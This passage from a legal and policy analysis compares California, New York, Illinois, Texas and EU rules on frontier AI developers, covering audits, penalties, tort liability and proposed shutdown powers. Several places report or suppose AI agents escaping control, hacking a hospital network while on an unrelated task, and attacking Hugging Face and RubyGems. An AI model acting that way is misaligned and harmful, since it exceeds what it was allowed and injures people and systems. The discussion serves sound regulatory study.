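Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with one section, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. Latham & Watkins and Levi and colleagues both wrongly describe the audit as covering the whole act. The auditor has no duty to check whether the developer reported an incident to the state or punished a whistleblower, but would still look at incidents indirectly, because the developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them.

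A must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. To protect its secrets, A may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. The act mentions "materials" but not the model itself, so A could argue that it doesn't have to let the auditor run tests on the model.

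Suppose the auditor compares A's customer list with its identity checks and finds that 200 customers used the advanced cyber functions before A had verified them. The auditor must decide whether A "substantially complied" with the law, a phrase the act doesn't define. If the auditor considers the lapse a material deviation, it must describe and explain the lapse and recommend how A could avoid another. The auditor must also assess A's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it, any conflicts of interest and the evidence they examined.

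The auditor doesn't have to assess whether A chose the right safeguards. A's framework treats a model as dangerous if it solves 15 of 40 hacking problems. If A had set the threshold at 35 and followed that rule, it could receive a clean report for a much more dangerous model. A company whose framework promised only "appropriate safeguards" would pass even more easily. The audit therefore makes companies more likely to keep their promises, but it doesn't require stronger promises and gives lawyers another reason to prefer vague ones.

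Within 30 days of receiving the report, A must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The same limits on redaction apply as for its framework. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

The officials don't automatically see more than the public. The act gives them access on request, but only "with redactions". A separate clause exempts unredacted reports that officials hold from the state's freedom of information law, so the drafters evidently expected officials to receive some. Giving the Attorney General the full report would be simpler, since its confidentiality is already protected.

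The act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. It requires A to hire an auditor every year from January 2028, but the first public reports may not appear until late 2028 or even 2029.

### Finding auditors who are independent

An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify at first. Accounting firms may know little about AI safety, while safety researchers may know little about auditing and may not be as independent as the law requires. Firms that audit cybersecurity might be able to learn what they need by 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit beforehand, which would also give auditors some practice.

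By law, neither the developer nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor therefore can't own shares in A or receive a bonus for a clean report. These rules don't stop an auditor from wanting to be hired again. If an audit firm has three clients that each pay it $5 million a year, offending one puts a third of its income at risk. The act doesn't limit how many years A can use the same firm.

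Non-profit groups have this problem too. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, so that the companies would keep working with them (CalMatters). An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose its fee and its access to the company's next model.

California has taken a first step toward a supply of AI auditors. According to the Governor's announcement, published by Random Length News, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who check compliance with state law, and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom signed both in September 2026 and ordered agencies to speed up their work on them. As the announcement describes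 them, neither law requires developers to hire a verifier or an auditor. The laws could still help Illinois, because a California-registered auditor could show clients there some evidence of independence.

Companies have also promised outside checks. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

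Embedded evaluators could see experiments and near misses that a yearly auditor would only read about. But NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the White House accord as nonbinding, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53 could still apply to what the company says about the arrangement. If A claimed that the evaluators were monitoring its dangerous experiments after they had left, the Attorney General could treat this as a false statement about how A manages catastrophic risk.

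### Who supervises and who pays for it

New York's office within the Department of Financial Services will be the most specialised among the three states' supervisors. Large frontier developers will fund it through assessments. They must renew their disclosure statements every two years, or every year in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins.

Illinois copied the funding method but gave the work to its emergency management agency. The agency estimates the yearly cost of running the scheme, charges each large frontier developer its pro rata share and recovers any shortfall from earlier years. The act doesn't specify whether "pro rata" means equal shares or shares based on size.

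Assessments on developers give a small office money for technical staff, so it doesn't have to compete with schools and roads for state funds. The office could become dependent on the companies it supervises, but less so than an auditor, because developers can't choose a different regulator. In Illinois, a company that doesn't file its statement can be fined $1,000 a day, which is only $365,000 a year, but the law also forbids it to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement.

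California has no such fee. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but only the Attorney General can seek penalties. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported in November that Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff could read a framework critically and recognise what was missing from a company's answer to a subpoena.

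### What a breach can cost

California, New York and Illinois all penalise large frontier developers for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking their own framework. Illinois also penalises them for skipping the audit. In California, the penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. Illinois allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and according to Latham & Watkins, New York does the same. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

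Suppose A sells its cyber functions without the promised checks, writes in its transparency report that it verified everyone, and never publishes a change to its framework. If each of these is one violation, the maximums are:

| Law | Calculation | Maximum for A |
|---|---|---|
| California | 3 × $1 million | $3 million |
| New York | $1 million + 2 × $3 million | $7 million |
| Illinois, from 2028 | $1 million + 2 × $3 million | $7 million |
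| European Union | 3% of $2 billion, for one fine | $60 million |

All three states together could collect $17 million from A, or 0.85% of its yearly revenue. The total could be far higher if courts counted violations differently, and neither the California nor the Illinois statute specifies how to count them. Suppose A broke its promise for seven days and 200 unverified customers used the functions. A court might count one broken promise, seven daily violations or 200 separate ones. The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $7 million or $200 million in California, and $1 million, $19 million or $598 million in Illinois. The Illinois figures treat every violation after the first as "subsequent", but A would argue that a violation is subsequent only if it follows an earlier penalty.

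California's largest penalty for a single violation, $1 million, is very small relative to the revenue of the largest companies. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of $47 billion in May 2026, and $1 million is about 0.002% of that, equivalent to about one dollar for someone who earns $50,000 a year. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue would be about $1.4 billion, or 1,400 times California's largest penalty.

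However, the $47 billion was a run rate, not turnover. A run rate is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, while turnover is what the company actually earned over the year. If a company's monthly revenue rises evenly from $1 billion in January to $4 billion in December, its run rate at the end of the year is $48 billion but its turnover is $30 billion. Its maximum EU fine, which is based on turnover, would be $900 million rather than $1.44 billion. A fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would depend on its 2025 turnover, which was probably much lower than the May figure because the company was growing quickly.

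A small penalty may also be less than the profit from a breach. A earns about $38 million a week. If the cyber functions bring in 5% of that, opening them a week early earns $1.9 million, nearly twice California's maximum for one violation. If the state discovers only one such breach in four, the expected penalty is at most $250,000, so a company that cared only about the fine would break its promise. Real companies also worry about customers, investors and other lawsuits, so a proven breach would cost A more than the statutory maximum.

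Legislators who want a stronger deterrent could raise the maximum penalty, but while developers still choose what goes into their frameworks, that would make it riskier for them to make precise promises. It would be better to set minimum standards first and then raise the penalties for missing them.

### Developer B's missing penalty

B has to report critical safety incidents, publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements, but California's penalty section covers only large frontier developers. If B's model escaped its control and injured someone, and B told nobody, the Attorney General couldn't use that section to fine it. Illinois's law has the same gap.

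The California Governor's Office (2025) described SB 53 as creating "a civil penalty for noncompliance" without mentioning this limit. The Legislature may have wanted to spare small firms, but B has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, and its duties are the least expensive in the law to meet. A modest penalty, such as $50,000 for a missing incident report, would make those duties enforceable without threatening the company.

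The Attorney General might be able to act against B under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by arguing that breaking SB 53 is an unlawful practice. B has no such protection in Europe. Three per cent of its $120 million revenue is $3.6 million, so the €15 million maximum applies instead, and the largest fine would exceed a tenth of B's annual revenue.

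### Enforcement so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but there is no publicly known action for a penalty under it. The Midas Project's February allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex hasn't led to one. Illinois and New York can't enforce their laws before January 2027.

The Hugging Face attack led to the first serious test of a state's power over a frontier developer, and California relied on older law. According to the California Attorney General's office, Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, a month before he served the subpoena, and the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

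Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. International Business Times UK describes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under the law of public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restoration of money or property gained through unfair competition, surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. The suit names two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it instead counted a violation by both for each of 100,000 misled customers, they would come to $500 million. The court orders may matter more than either sum, because a judge could require specific safeguards, while SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the company.

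The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 penalises a similar breach, but covers only a developer's published framework. A company that breaks its internal rules may still violate general law if it told the public that those rules were in place.

No court has ruled on the allegations. An auditor with a legal right to see A's records every year would start with much more than Bonta says his investigators have received from OpenAI. But the auditor would be looking for breaches of the framework, and might never examine a test environment that the framework didn't mention.

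California also has money at stake when it acts against these companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The Attorney General sued OpenAI despite this, but legislators who depend on that revenue may hesitate to adopt stricter rules.

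### California's proposals for stronger checks

In his September order, Newsom asked how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their frameworks. He also asked about a shutdown switch and wider incident reporting. Four advisers from universities, technology companies and earlier federal administrations helped write the agencies' November recommendations.

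Under the central proposal, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed verification organisations would turn these into tests, assess models throughout development and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or expertise.

This would let someone other than the developer judge whether its safeguards were adequate. If the state required identity checks for any model that could match a human expert at an eight-hour hacking task, a verification organisation would choose the problems and the passing score. A could no longer exempt its model by raising its own trigger from 15 to 20. The organisation could replace the problems every few months without waiting for the Legislature, which partly answers the objection that tests written into law become outdated.

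The arrangement would give private bodies considerable public power, and developers would look for the most lenient body. The advisers therefore suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies choose their evaluators, CalMatters reported. A could still pay for the work, but the organisation wouldn't lose its next contract with A over a harsh report. Assignment is a better remedy for the "soft pressure" Saurous described than a ban on financial interests, and California should adopt it even if the other proposals fail.

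It is less clear which companies the standards would bind. The Governor's announcement refers to all AI companies, but C and thousands of firms like it could not easily afford continuous testing. UA.News refers to major developers of advanced systems, and a standard limited to them might leave out even B, depending on how a bill defined "major".

#### Emergency shutdowns

Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down. State officials could order a shutdown given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control. CalMatters describes this power as being for cases where the company refuses to act.

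If A's agents were attacking hospitals and A refused to suspend them, officials could issue an order that took effect immediately. A could ask a court to block the order temporarily. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, perhaps disabling the cyber functions while leaving office customers connected. They would also have to lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

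The strongest feature of this design is that it takes effect immediately, since the Hugging Face attack lasted only about two and a half days. But OpenAI says it learned of that attack from Hugging Face, so officials would probably have had nothing to act on until it was over. A shutdown power needs fast detection and reporting to be useful, though even in this case it could have kept the same models out of further tests until OpenAI had repaired its test environment.

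CalMatters quoted no opponents of the proposals. But the objection open-weight developers raised to SB 1047's shutdown requirement still applies, so any bill should require control only over copies the developer runs or can disable. An official could also order a shutdown by mistake, and stopping a widely used model could disrupt banks or hospitals that depend on it. Court review and using the least restrictive measure reduce that danger, but a company could lose a lot of money before a judge heard the case.

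#### Limits on AI that builds AI

The recommendations would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Supporters worry that such systems could improve faster than people can understand or control them. The Governor's announcement defines this as a model designing its successor "without human input", so a company might escape the cap by having an engineer approve each design. CalMatters describes broader limits on using AI to design AI, which could cover the coding agents that A's employees already use.

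Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A developer might report that agents running their own experiments used 10% of its research computing in January and 40% in December. Officials could use those figures to see how quickly this work was growing and to choose a cap, though the figures wouldn't prove that the work was dangerous. It makes sense to enact disclosure first because it doesn't require agreement on where assistance ends and self-improvement begins.

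#### Support and opposition

Governor-elect Becerra backs "real shutdown authority". Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 working group, welcomed the report's treatment of independent evaluation but didn't endorse every proposal. For now the report leaves out discrimination, job losses and risks to children's mental health, which may matter more to many voters than an attack that hasn't happened. The advisers argue that a system of credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk would later make it easier to test for other harms.

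Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers. The President also wants faster development to compete with China, and a cap on self-improvement would conflict with that aim more directly than SB 53 does. If the cap applied only to companies in California, they might also move their self-improvement research elsewhere. Requiring outside tests would be easier to defend, because every company that signed the White House accord has already accepted the idea of an external auditor.

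## How other developers answer for harm

Developer C, which fine-tunes an open-weight model, does not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents to the state. If its model hurts somebody, the victim can still sue, and officials can act if C misled its customers. The laws that allow this are older than SB 53 and also apply to A and B. California relied on them when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

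| Tool | What the claimant must prove | Who may act | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The person harmed | Compensation |
| Product liability | The product had a defect, and the defect caused the harm | The person harmed | Compensation |
| Consumer protection | The company misled consumers about something important, or treated them unfairly | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); in some states, consumers | Court orders, penalties, refunds |
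| Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act | The company developed or deployed an AI system in a way the act forbids, in most cases intentionally | The Texas Attorney General | Civil penalties |

### Negligence

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused their loss as a result. American judges sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a precaution is necessary if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, the expected harm is $10,000 a year. Under the formula, a developer would be negligent for refusing to spend $6,000 a year to remove the risk, but not for refusing to spend $15,000.

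Courts rarely have such numbers, so they often look at what other careful companies do. Published guidance is starting to provide a benchmark for AI agents. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes ten practices that three federal agencies released on 16 October. The agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. The practices are voluntary, but a hospital attacked by C's agent could cite them as evidence of what reasonable care involves. A's safety framework could be used against A in the same way, because a published promise shows that A knew about a risk and thought the precaution was practical.

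A developer can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a leading summary of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was itself responsible for a wrong answer it gave.

It is less clear which company should pay when one builds the model, another turns it into an agent and a third uses it. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term can settle which of the two pays, but it doesn't bind a third party that never signed it, such as a hospital.

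Negligence law also offers little protection when the loss is only financial. Courts in many states, including California, generally don't award lost income to people who had no relationship with the defendant unless they also suffered injury or property damage. A shop that loses a week's sales because an AI agent attacked its internet provider might therefore recover nothing.

### Product liability

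In a product liability case, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The defect can be a flawed design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning. Manufacturing faults are a poor fit for AI because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so most claims will concern design or warnings.

For a design claim, many states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, such as the same model with a filter that blocks cyberattacks. The court then weighs the filter's cost against the harm it would have prevented, much as in a negligence case. So although lawyers call this strict liability, the developer can often defend itself by showing that its choices were sensible.

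Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed in 2025, without deciding whether they would succeed. *St. Clair v. X.AI*, filed in New York in 2026, tests how far a developer is responsible for its users' actions. The plaintiff alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) notes that she sued only the developer and did not identify the users. Her claims include negligence, public nuisance and all three kinds of product defect.

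Social media companies have long avoided similar claims through Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* that the law is generally thought not to cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the content.

### Consumer protection

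To stop a deceptive practice, officials usually have to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. They don't have to show that anyone was injured. Federal law also forbids unfair practices, which cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If C advertised its model as "safe for hospitals" without testing it, the claim would be deceptive even if no patient was harmed. If C made no safety claims, officials would have to prove unfairness, which is harder.

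Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's deceptive trade practices law on 23 October 2026. The state accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while its safeguards fail to protect users, including children (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one breach of SB 53. Texas also wants a court-appointed expert to approve OpenAI's new models.

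Florida's suit, which also names Altman, similarly asks a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without "third-party approved safety guardrails", according to Dickinson Wright. Neither state has a law like California's SB 53, but both are asking for more than SB 53 requires, since California lets developers release models without anyone's approval. If either court agrees, a lawsuit about past conduct will have placed stricter advance controls on one company than SB 53 places on the whole industry.

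The FTC is investigating too. Lau and colleagues report that in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas for documents on their security incidents, safeguards and marketing, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has less power to obtain money from companies than many state attorneys general. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that it couldn't obtain refunds under the legal provision it usually used to seek court orders. The FTC more often secures an order about a company's future conduct and seeks penalties if the company violates it.

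Legal action by states can still end in very large payments. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed young people. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but accepted limits on teenagers' use and an independent auditor. The case concerned social media, and the wider litigation had been running since 2022.

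### Texas's law on forbidden uses

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, has no compute or revenue threshold. It covers anyone who does business in Texas, develops or deploys an AI system there, or makes a product that Texans use, according to Mondaq's *Texas Joins The AI Regulation Wave*. A, B and C therefore have the same duties. National Law Review's *TRAIGA* lists what private companies may not do with an AI system:

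- intentionally encourage people to harm themselves or others, or to commit crimes;
- produce child sexual abuse material or certain sexual deepfakes, if that is the system's sole purpose;
- impair people's constitutional rights;
- unlawfully discriminate against a protected group.

A developer can break this law before anyone is hurt, so it regulates conduct rather than strictly outcomes. Many bad outcomes are also legal under the act. A hiring tool that rejects more women than men doesn't violate it for that reason alone, because the state must prove that the company meant to discriminate. But intent can be inferred from behaviour. Mondaq gives the example of a company that keeps using a scoring tool after its own audits repeatedly show that the tool marks down a protected group.

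Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, and a company has 60 days after a notice of violation to correct it. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

This procedure suits a chatbot that encourages self-harm, because C could retrain or withdraw the chatbot within 60 days. It would do little about an agent that attacked a hospital on its own initiative, because C would not have intended the attack and could not undo it.

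An earlier version of the bill would have required risk management policies and assessments before deployment, and would have banned unintended bias. Business groups objected, and that version never left committee, according to Mondaq's *Texas' AI Law Is Now In Effect* (2026). The final act offers companies a "regulatory sandbox" to test new systems with temporary legal protection and limited liability (Holland & Knight's *Privacy Legislation In Texas* (2026)). Enforcement may become stricter under the state's newly elected attorney general, who will inherit the OpenAI case. Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas* reports that he or she and the new governor have promised more regulation and consumer protection.

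Some laws also require small developers to act before harm occurs because of what their product does. California's "Adam's Law", signed in September 2026, requires companion chatbot operators that admit children to assess risks and have independent safety audits. An intentional violation can cost $15,000 per affected child, and some people who are harmed can sue, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). C would have to comply if it turned its model into a companion chatbot for teenagers.

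### When liability is enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He asked when the threat of paying for harm makes people careful enough, and when the state should set safety rules beforehand. His answer depended on four considerations:

- **Who knows the risk.** If a company understands its dangers and the cost of preventing them better than a regulator does, liability lets it choose the best precautions.
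- **Whether the injurer can pay.** A company ignores any part of the harm that exceeds its assets.
- **Whether anyone would sue.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.
- **What each system costs to run.** Courts are expensive, but they are needed only after harm. Regulation costs money every year, even when companies are careful.

Shavell concluded that knowledge and running costs are usually reasons to prefer liability, while regulation is better when companies can't pay for the harm they cause or are unlikely to be sued for it. Where neither system worked well alone, he recommended using both. He also argued that obeying safety rules shouldn't automatically protect a company from lawsuits, because the company would then have no reason to take useful precautions the rules missed.

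His point about knowledge applies well to large AI developers, which know far more about their models than any state office does. It may not apply to C, which downloaded its model from another company and may never have tested it for dangerous abilities. A regulator who had read the original developer's reports could know more than C about the risks.

### A developer with little to lose

Suppose developer C has $20 million in assets, and each year its model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion ÷ 10,000, or $100,000 a year. But C can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is only $20 million ÷ 10,000, or $2,000 a year.

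C could remove the risk with a precaution that costs $50,000 a year. The precaution is worth buying for society because it prevents $100,000 in expected harm, but it would cost C $48,000 more than it saves C. A court applying Hand's formula would find C negligent, but only after the disaster, and the judgment could do no more than bankrupt C.

In general, a company that cares only about money takes a precaution if

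cost of the precaution < probability of harm × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets.

If A has $5 billion in assets and faces the same risk, its expected liability is the full $100,000, so it buys the precaution. A company would need $500 million in assets for its expected liability to equal the precaution's $50,000 cost.

Even a rich company may be careless if victims often can't prove their case. If victims would win only 40% of the time, A's expected liability falls to $40,000 and C's to $800, so A has no financial reason to buy the precaution either.

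Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. An insurer covering the whole $1 billion would have to charge C at least $100,000 a year if C skipped the precaution and could charge much less if C took it, so C would save money by taking it. But the insurer would have to estimate a risk with no history of similar losses. It would also have to check that C was taking the precaution, because otherwise C could pay the lower premium and skip it.

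Liability therefore deters a poor company less than a rich one. SB 53 places its duties that apply before any harm occurs on the rich companies, which already have the most to lose in court, and relies on liability to deter the poor ones. This makes sense only if the poor companies are less able to cause a catastrophe, or if the duties would cost them more than the added safety is worth.

### Whether small developers are less dangerous

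C's abilities depend less on its own budget than on the best model it can download. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it put the average gap at about three months, using an index that combines many tests. The two estimates used different methods. Both cover general ability, so the gap in hacking or biology could be wider or narrower. Still, they suggest that small companies can obtain abilities near the frontier within months or a couple of years.

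Even a few months' delay gives software companies time to fix flaws and officials time to prepare. But once an equally capable open-weight model exists, C can run it without A's identity checks and monitoring.

Running a model is also much cheaper than training one. If each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had needed one processor rented at $2 an hour, running them all for 60 hours would have cost $84,000. The assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that C could afford many agents.

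The risk also depends on the number of small developers. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9.5%. The premise that small developers are less dangerous is therefore reasonable for the newest abilities, but it weakens as more developers gain them.

### Whether compliance costs too much

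The cost argument is stronger, because writing a framework takes much the same work whether a company has 50 employees or 5,000. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (Renda et al., 2021), prepared for the European Commission, estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These figures are only a rough guide, because the study covered rules for uses such as hiring software, and a catastrophic-risk framework could cost more or less.

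The higher set-up figure would be about 2% of C's assets but about 0.02% of A's yearly revenue. In the example, C's expected harm is $100,000 a year, so a full management system would barely pay for itself even if it removed all the risk, while the $50,000 precaution would clearly pay for itself.

The figures support exempting C from the full set of duties, but not from all of them. A legislature could require anyone who releases a modified version of a highly capable model to check whether the original safeguards still work. C would then have a reason to find out that its fine-tuning had removed the model's refusals to help with weapons. This duty should depend on the original model's capability, because C's compute and revenue are poor measures of the danger.

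### One attack under both systems

Suppose a customer asks an agent to compare the prices of medical supplies. The agent finds a stolen password, enters a hospital's network and corrupts its equipment. Repairs cost $30 million, and a patient receives a harmful dose. If this counts as a loss of control under SB 53, the consequences depend on which developer made the agent's model.

| Question | Developer A | Developer C |
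|---|---|---|
| Did it have to publish its safety plans before the attack? | Yes | No |
| Must it report the attack to California? | Yes, within 15 days | No |
| Can California seek a penalty under SB 53? | Yes, if A broke its framework or failed to report | No |
| Can the hospital and the patient sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Can officials act on misleading safety claims? | Yes | Yes |
| What records may show how careful it was? | Its framework, test results and internal approvals | Whatever C chose to keep |
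| How much of a $30 million judgment could it pay? | All of it | At most $20 million |

A can't avoid the lawsuits by showing that it followed SB 53. The act's duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and the act does not limit existing rights or remedies. Even if A followed its framework, a jury could decide that the framework was weak and that a reasonable developer would have done more. The hospital could also use any breach of the framework as evidence of carelessness.

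The hospital would have a harder time against C. It would have to find out what C knew and which safeguards C had removed, and it could still be left $10 million short. If the attack had cost $1 billion, C would have left $980 million unpaid. The hospital might also sue the company that released the original weights, which probably has more money, but that company would argue that C's changes caused the harm and that it had no control over C's copy.

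### Relying on outcomes alone

Some people would drop advance rules and let the courts deal with harm. Courts can adapt to new facts without waiting for a legislature. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). A start-up that harms nobody also pays nothing for compliance and can hire engineers before lawyers. Legislators don't have to guess which dangers will matter or whether 10^26 operations is the right threshold.

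These are good reasons to rely on liability for common, visible harms. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the victim usually knows which company to sue, and the company can usually pay. Catastrophic harm is different because money can't bring back the dead. Liability applies only after the harm, so it can prevent catastrophes only by deterring companies, and this deterrent is weakest for companies like C.

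Causation can also be very hard to prove. In May 2026, attackers added hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry of software that programmers share. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers only later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and that OpenAI was still investigating. The package names in that attack contained clues, but if somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer and deletes the logs, investigators may never identify the model.

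Lawsuits also produce information late. The Meta settlement came about four years after the wider litigation began. A verdict that took as long would usually concern an AI model that its developer had long since replaced.

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) gives another reason to look at a company's procedures before harm occurs. It distinguishes rules that prescribe a technology, rules that require an outcome, and rules that require a company to plan and manage its own risks. For example, a regulator might require a factory to install a certain filter, to keep emissions below a limit, or to study its pollution and write a plan for reducing it. Outcome rules work well when the regulator can measure the outcome. Management rules suit industries in which companies differ and good outcomes are hard to measure, as in food safety.

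SB 53 mostly regulates how developers manage risk, a choice supported by how hard catastrophic risk is to measure. A developer with a 1-in-100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. An official looking only at outcomes couldn't distinguish that developer from a much safer one. But management rules work only if somebody checks that companies follow their plans.

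*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives. One would give companies immunity from lawsuits if they accepted measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. Immunity is worth only $2,000 a year to C, much less than an audit would cost. The other is a no-fault fund that would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. It could pay victims what C can't, but it would make C more careful only if careless companies had to contribute more.

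### Federal liability bills

Hacking laws were written for people who meant to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and a victim who loses at least $5,000 can sue. A developer whose AI agent broke in without being instructed to can argue that nobody intended it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is testing this in a suit against OpenAI under California's computer fraud law. OpenAI is fighting the suit.

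Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would cover:

- operators who knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss;
- developers who knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

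Developers could face civil and criminal liability, and federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop a company's hacking offences. A would find it hard to deny knowing that its model could hack, because the model solved 17 of 40 hacking problems in A's own tests. A court would have to decide whether A's identity checks and monitoring were reasonable.

C could argue in its defence that it never tested its model. The words "reason to know" limit this defence, since the original developer may have published results that C should have read. Without those words, the bill would reward companies for not testing.

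Criminal liability also partly solves the problem of limited assets. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". The owners of a company worth $20 million can let it go bankrupt, but a chief executive can't use bankruptcy to avoid prison. But executives may become reluctant to record test results that prosecutors could later use, so the bill would work better alongside a legal duty to test.

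Hawley compared AI agents to other products and argued that those who break something should pay for it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he predicted liable companies would pay "a little bit more attention" to how they train their models. The calculation above suggests that he is right about A, but that damages alone would have little effect on C.

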